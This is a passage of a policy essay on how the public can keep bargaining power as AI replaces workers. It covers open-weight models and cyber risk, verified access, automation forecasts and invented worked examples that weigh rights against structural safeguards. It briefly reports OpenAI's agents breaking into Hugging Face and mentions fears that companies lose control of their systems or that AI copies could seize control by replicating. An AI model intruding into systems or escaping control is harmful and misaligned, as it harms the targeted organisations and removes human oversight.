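How much harm has followed is disputed. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in autumn 2026 that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a closed model with strong hacking abilities, had become open-weight in April. He thought GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, and that there was little public evidence of a great change more than a month after its release. A wave of critical software vulnerabilities then followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but said he was nervous about it, and that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive period of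 repairs. He noted that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack.

Open models can also help defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, calls this overstated because hospitals can't change their methods within a week, as ransomware gangs can.

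Delangue's argument is strongest for software, where one company's repair can protect millions of users. It is much weaker for biology, where protection can't be sent out like a software update. A model that helped people make a dangerous pathogen could therefore do great harm before any defence was ready.

### Verified access

Stanger argues that a powerful AI system can't be open to everyone, usable anonymously and safe for everyone at the same time. She would give up anonymity for the most dangerous capabilities by requiring users to prove who and where they are, much as drivers need a licence. Less dangerous capabilities would stay open to all.

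Giving only verified users access could preserve some dispersal, because hospitals, universities and security firms could all use capabilities that would be reckless to publish. But a verified user could pass on downloaded weights, so these capabilities would have to stay on machines that a provider controls. The provider could then cut users off, as could whoever issues the credentials. A government that issued them might refuse them to journalists or its political opponents. When Anthropic held back its most capable model in April, it alone chose the roughly 50 partners who could use the model.

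Stanger proposes other protections against this kind of control. Operators would prove what software their machines run without being able to read users' activity, as Apple already does with one of its cloud services. Users could take their history to another provider, as they can with a phone number. Local institutions such as public libraries would run their own AI systems, connected by open protocols. She estimates that 100 to 150 founding institutions would cost $1 billion to $1.5 billion over three years.

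The libraries would have their own boards, so a company that abused its position could not switch them all off. However, Stanger wants to deliberately limit each system's computing power. That suits a town archive, but it would leave the libraries too weak to rival a government or a large AI company. People would probably also need a law that lets them move their history, since companies gain by making it hard to leave.

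### Which parts enforce themselves

A model downloaded onto hardware its owner controls comes closest to being a self-enforcing safeguard. The owner can keep using it without the developer's permission, a court's help or a job. A ruler could ban the model, but his police would have to find every copy, and the owners would have a reason to hide them.

This protection weakens over time, because an old model is less useful against newer ones. It lasts only if someone keeps publishing better models, and no one has to. Nvidia's treatment of Hugging Face and a provider's decision to verify a user are also voluntary. Fair access to chips depends on governments as well as sellers. The companies that earn money by hosting open models have the clearest motive to defend future releases, and they could pay for some of the training if today's developers stopped publishing.

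## Which protections to secure first

Companies would fight a law that gave half their shares to a public fund, and generals would object to a lock on their AI systems that only a legislature could open. To overcome these opponents, people have to use some of their leverage, for instance by striking or voting out politicians who side with the opponents. They can't win every fight at once, and any leverage they save may be worth less later. Which protections they should seek first therefore depends partly on how long their leverage will last.

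### How far AI has replaced people

The most detailed measurements come from AI research itself. METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 times if the comparison includes other companies' models.

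Anthropic's researchers still direct the work and use AI mainly as an assistant, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* If they walked out now, the company would lose their work and most of the benefit of the AI. AI may have increased their leverage for now, but METR saw signs that AI would soon contribute more work fully autonomously, which would reduce that leverage.

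AI is also less reliable at everyday research than public tests suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam used figures from Google and OpenAI on tasks that their staff gave to AI. At Google, AI succeeded four times out of five on tasks that would take a person about nine minutes. The figure for OpenAI was 16 minutes, after Naam adjusted it for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on public tests were more than 30 times as long. His findings don't contradict METR's, because a company can speed up its research by giving AI thousands of short tasks while people do the long ones.

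Air traffic controllers are a small example among officials. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), the US Federal Aviation Administration was extending an AI tool that advises on congestion to all American airspace in November 2026. The tool doesn't replace controllers. But in 1981 the government dismissed more than 11,000 striking controllers and kept a reduced service running with supervisors, military staff and controllers who had stayed at work. Tools that let fewer people handle the same traffic would make that easier to repeat.

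Armies still need people too. In 2023 the US Defense Department launched a programme called Replicator to field thousands of autonomous systems, but the country has about 1.3 million people on active duty. The number of drones also doesn't show how many soldiers a government could do without, because people supply and repair the drones.

For the wider workforce, the economists Anton Korinek and Charles Jones and three colleagues modelled three scenarios to 2030. They did this for the Anthropic Institute, which is affiliated with Anthropic, and did not say how likely each scenario was. Qazinform's *AI could boost U.S. GDP by up to 32% by 2030* reports that workers' share of American income falls from 60 per cent to about 56 per cent in the middle scenario and 45 per cent in the extreme one. A Financial Times survey of 94 economists in Asia, Europe and the United States suggested that AI would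 not cause mass unemployment in the next ten years, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *金融時報調查：未來10年AI帶動全球經濟 不致造成大規模失業*.

Income is an imperfect guide to leverage. In the extreme scenario, office workers' wages fall, but those in jobs such as construction, repair and transport rise by about a third compared with a future without AI, because workers in these jobs become relatively scarce. These workers might therefore gain leverage, but it would protect the wider public only if they were willing to use it on the public's behalf.

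### Forecasts from 2027 to 2098

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its *AI 2027* scenario, expects rapid change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

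The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records. Its panel's median date for AGI was much later, 2050, according to Lee (2026) in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. The panel's definition required AI to outperform a top professional across nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The institute asked in April and May, before METR's assessment, so some panellists may have changed their minds since.

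Small changes in a question or a model can move the date by decades. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports on a December 2024 survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have a 50 per cent chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. Asked instead about automating every occupation, they gave 2098. Both questions were about what machines could do, not when employers would use them, so slow adoption can't explain the gap.

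METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) noted that changing one assumption in the AI Futures Project's model could move the predicted date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. The project then added two other methods and found in August that all three gave similar dates. That is mildly reassuring, though the same people chose the assumptions for each.

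Recent experience supports the earlier dates. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. Skilled forecasters had underestimated AI the most and experts somewhat less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. But someone who predicts AI progress well may still be wrong about how soon a government will replace its police.

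Physical work may also take longer to automate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that people would have to help build the first capable general-purpose robots, so this automation would start fairly gradually. In 2025 the world was making perhaps 10,000 humanoid robots a year. Even if AI could do all office work by 2028, governments might need dockers, drivers and soldiers for years afterwards. But they would only have to replace enough of these workers to keep food and power flowing during a strike.

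With forecasts this far apart, planning for one date would be a mistake. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under half. He argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that or if it fails when the crucial events come later.

### An example with a limited budget

Suppose the AI transition lasts 5 years and we care about the 30 years after it. The public can win a written right, a structural safeguard such as a key held by a rival institution, or both. These numbers are invented:

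| | Written right | Structural safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it works during the transition | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Chance that it works afterwards | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Expected years of protection | 10 | 18 |
| Cost in units of leverage | 2 | 6 |
| Years of protection per unit | 5 | 3 |

The right gives 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 10 years and the structure gives 0.6 × 5 + 0.5 × 30 = 18. The right does better at first because courts and officials already know how to apply it, but it loses most of its force afterwards. It is still the better bargain per unit of leverage. If *r* is its chance of working after the transition, that remains true as long as

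(4 + 30*r*) / 2 > 3,

which means that *r* is above about 0.07. People who think the right would be almost worthless after the transition should prefer the structure, while those who think it would keep even a tenth of its force should not, at least on this measure.

But the protection that gives the most years per unit isn't always the best choice. With 6 units, the public could secure the structure and expect 18 years of protection, or secure the right, expect 10 years and have 4 units left. The right is the better choice only if those 4 units can secure something else worth more than 8 years. Two more clauses protecting the same freedom probably wouldn't add that much.

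With 8 units, the public could secure both safeguards. If they failed independently, at least one would work 92 per cent of the time during the transition and 60 per cent of the time afterwards, giving 22.6 years of protection in total. That is less than 28 years, the sum of 10 and 18, because both would often protect people at the same time. The real total would probably be even lower, since a ruler who could ignore one safeguard might be able to ignore both.

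The choice also depends on how long the transition lasts. If it lasts only one year, the right needs a 0.15 chance of working afterwards to remain the better choice per unit. If it lasts ten years, the right is the better choice even if it is useless afterwards. Slowing AI development could therefore be worth pursuing as a protection in itself. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause because they fear that companies will lose control of their systems, but a pause would also prolong the period in which rulers need people. However, someone would have to enforce the pause, and a government that decides which companies may train AI gains power over all of them.

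The structure takes more units to secure than the right, so it is worth choosing only if it lasts. If its chance of working after the transition were 0.2 instead of 0.5, it would give 9 years of protection for 6 units, which is worse than the right in every way. The sceptics' arguments therefore weaken the case for structure more than the case for rights, because structure's value depends much more on what happens after rulers stop needing people.

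### Prices that change over time

Some protections become harder to secure the longer people wait, although the example treats the difficulty as fixed. While engineers are designing a military AI system, they can fairly easily build in a lock that needs several keys. Once the army depends on the system, officers can argue that changing it would leave the country undefended.

A public stake in AI companies may also become harder to win. In November 2026, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, its price range valued the company at up to $1.4 trillion. At that price, a 1 per cent stake would cost $14 billion. If the government took shares instead of buying them, the founders would oppose it, and so would the pension funds and small savers who had bought shares.

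Other protections become easier to secure with practice or preparation. A right to organise can make every later protection easier to win. For example, a union or party can campaign for a wealth fund far more effectively than scattered individuals can. Rights that people exercise together also have a better record than rights they exercise alone, but organisations take years to grow, so this advantage depends on a fairly long transition.

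Shares that start out widely spread may not stay that way. If the government gives every citizen shares and lets them sell, poorer people may sell early to pay their bills, and a few buyers could end up owning most of the shares. Trammell and Ho mention that a government might restrict such sales. This would keep ownership dispersed, but it would also stop people from selling their own shares in an emergency.

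How quickly a protection can be put in place matters most if AI makes everything else faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a hypothetical twentieth century running at ten times its actual speed, in which the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. A legislature that normally takes two years to set up a new institution may finish after the danger has arrived, but it may be able to extend an existing law to AI within weeks.

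### The danger of making a mistake permanent

Durability is an advantage only if the arrangement is a good one. Suppose an international agreement gave every current government a permanent key to the most powerful AI systems. A dictator with a key could veto any later attempt to share control with the people he rules, as slaveholders once used their seats in the US Senate to protect slavery.

AI could make such mistakes harder to correct. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that two countries might build a treaty into their automated armies, which would then enforce it indefinitely, even if both governments came to regret it. Nobody yet knows whether some AI systems will deserve rights. Permanently denying them rights could be a terrible wrong, but permanently giving each copy a vote could hand control to whichever system copied itself fastest.

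One way to keep options open is to let an arrangement expire unless people renew it. In another invented example, a proposed structure has a 0.7 chance of being well designed, in which case it gives the same 18 years of protection as before. It has a 0.3 chance of entrenching the wrong people, which does as much harm as losing 20 years of protection. If the structure is permanent, its expected value is

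0.7 × 18 − 0.3 × 20 = 6.6.

Now suppose it expires after the 5-year transition. A bad design then lapses after doing only 3 years' worth of harm. A good one gives 3 years of protection during the transition and another 15 if people manage to renew it. If the chance of renewal is *p*, the expected value is

0.7 × (3 + 15*p*) − 0.3 × 3,

which is higher than 6.6 only if *p* is above about 0.51. Renewal would come up just when the public had lost its leverage, and a ruler who disliked the structure could get rid of it by doing nothing. An expiry date is therefore much safer for a power that the ruler wants to keep, such as an emergency power, than for a limit that he wants to escape. England's Parliament used the same logic when it granted William III his money for only a few years at a time.

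It may be better to keep limits on rulers in force until people agree to replace them, and to give those they leave out a say in replacing them. For example, the public might entrench regular elections and a broad right to vote but leave the size of each citizen's dividend to ordinary law. Later voters could then correct a mistake about the dividend more easily than one about who may vote.

Waiting for a better design also carries risks. Trammell and Ho expect technology to create more ways of sharing control over machines, but warn that the set of politically feasible options may begin to shrink. People may also be more willing to share power before they know who will win. Postponing every decision could therefore let the current leaders decide the outcome by themselves.

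### Structure before rights, or rights before structure

The best order depends on how much leverage people have now, how quickly they will lose it, and whether securing one protection makes the other easier to secure. Suppose the public can't carry leverage over to the next year, when it will have only 3 units. Securing the right still takes 2 units and securing the structure takes 6, unless a year of organising under the right halves the amount needed for the structure to 3.

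| Leverage this year | Does the right make the structure cheaper? | Result of seeking structure first | Result of seeking the right first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 units | No | Both | The right only |
| 6 units | Yes | Both | Both |
| 4 units | No | The right only, a year late | The right only |
| 4 units | Yes | The right only, a year late | Both |

In the first row, the public has to secure the structure now because it will never again have enough units to do so. If it starts with the right, it has 4 units left this year and 3 next year, and neither is enough for the structure. In the last row, a public that holds out for the structure wastes its strongest year, when a modest right would have given people time to organise and win the structure afterwards.

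Seeking structure first therefore makes most sense when people are strong now but expect to weaken quickly, and when they can name who would hold the new power and explain why those holders would use it well. A narrow lock on a military AI system fits these conditions better than a plan to redistribute every large company, because it takes less to achieve and a mistake in it would affect fewer decisions. Seeking a right first is better when people are too weak to win structure, have several years to organise, or don't yet agree on who should hold the new power. The right needs to help them act together, since a promise of income they can't enforce wouldn't help them win structure later.

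The forecasts imply different orders for securing protections. If AI can replace most researchers and office workers in 2027, a new union may have about a year to become strong before many of its members lose their bargaining power, but it may have decades if the Forecasting Research Institute's panel is right. A public that can't tell which forecast is right could defend its existing rights to organise and vote, and press for locks on military systems while engineers are still designing them. The locks would give it some protection if the transition were short, and a longer transition would give unions and parties time to bargain over ownership, which is harder to win and easier to get wrong.
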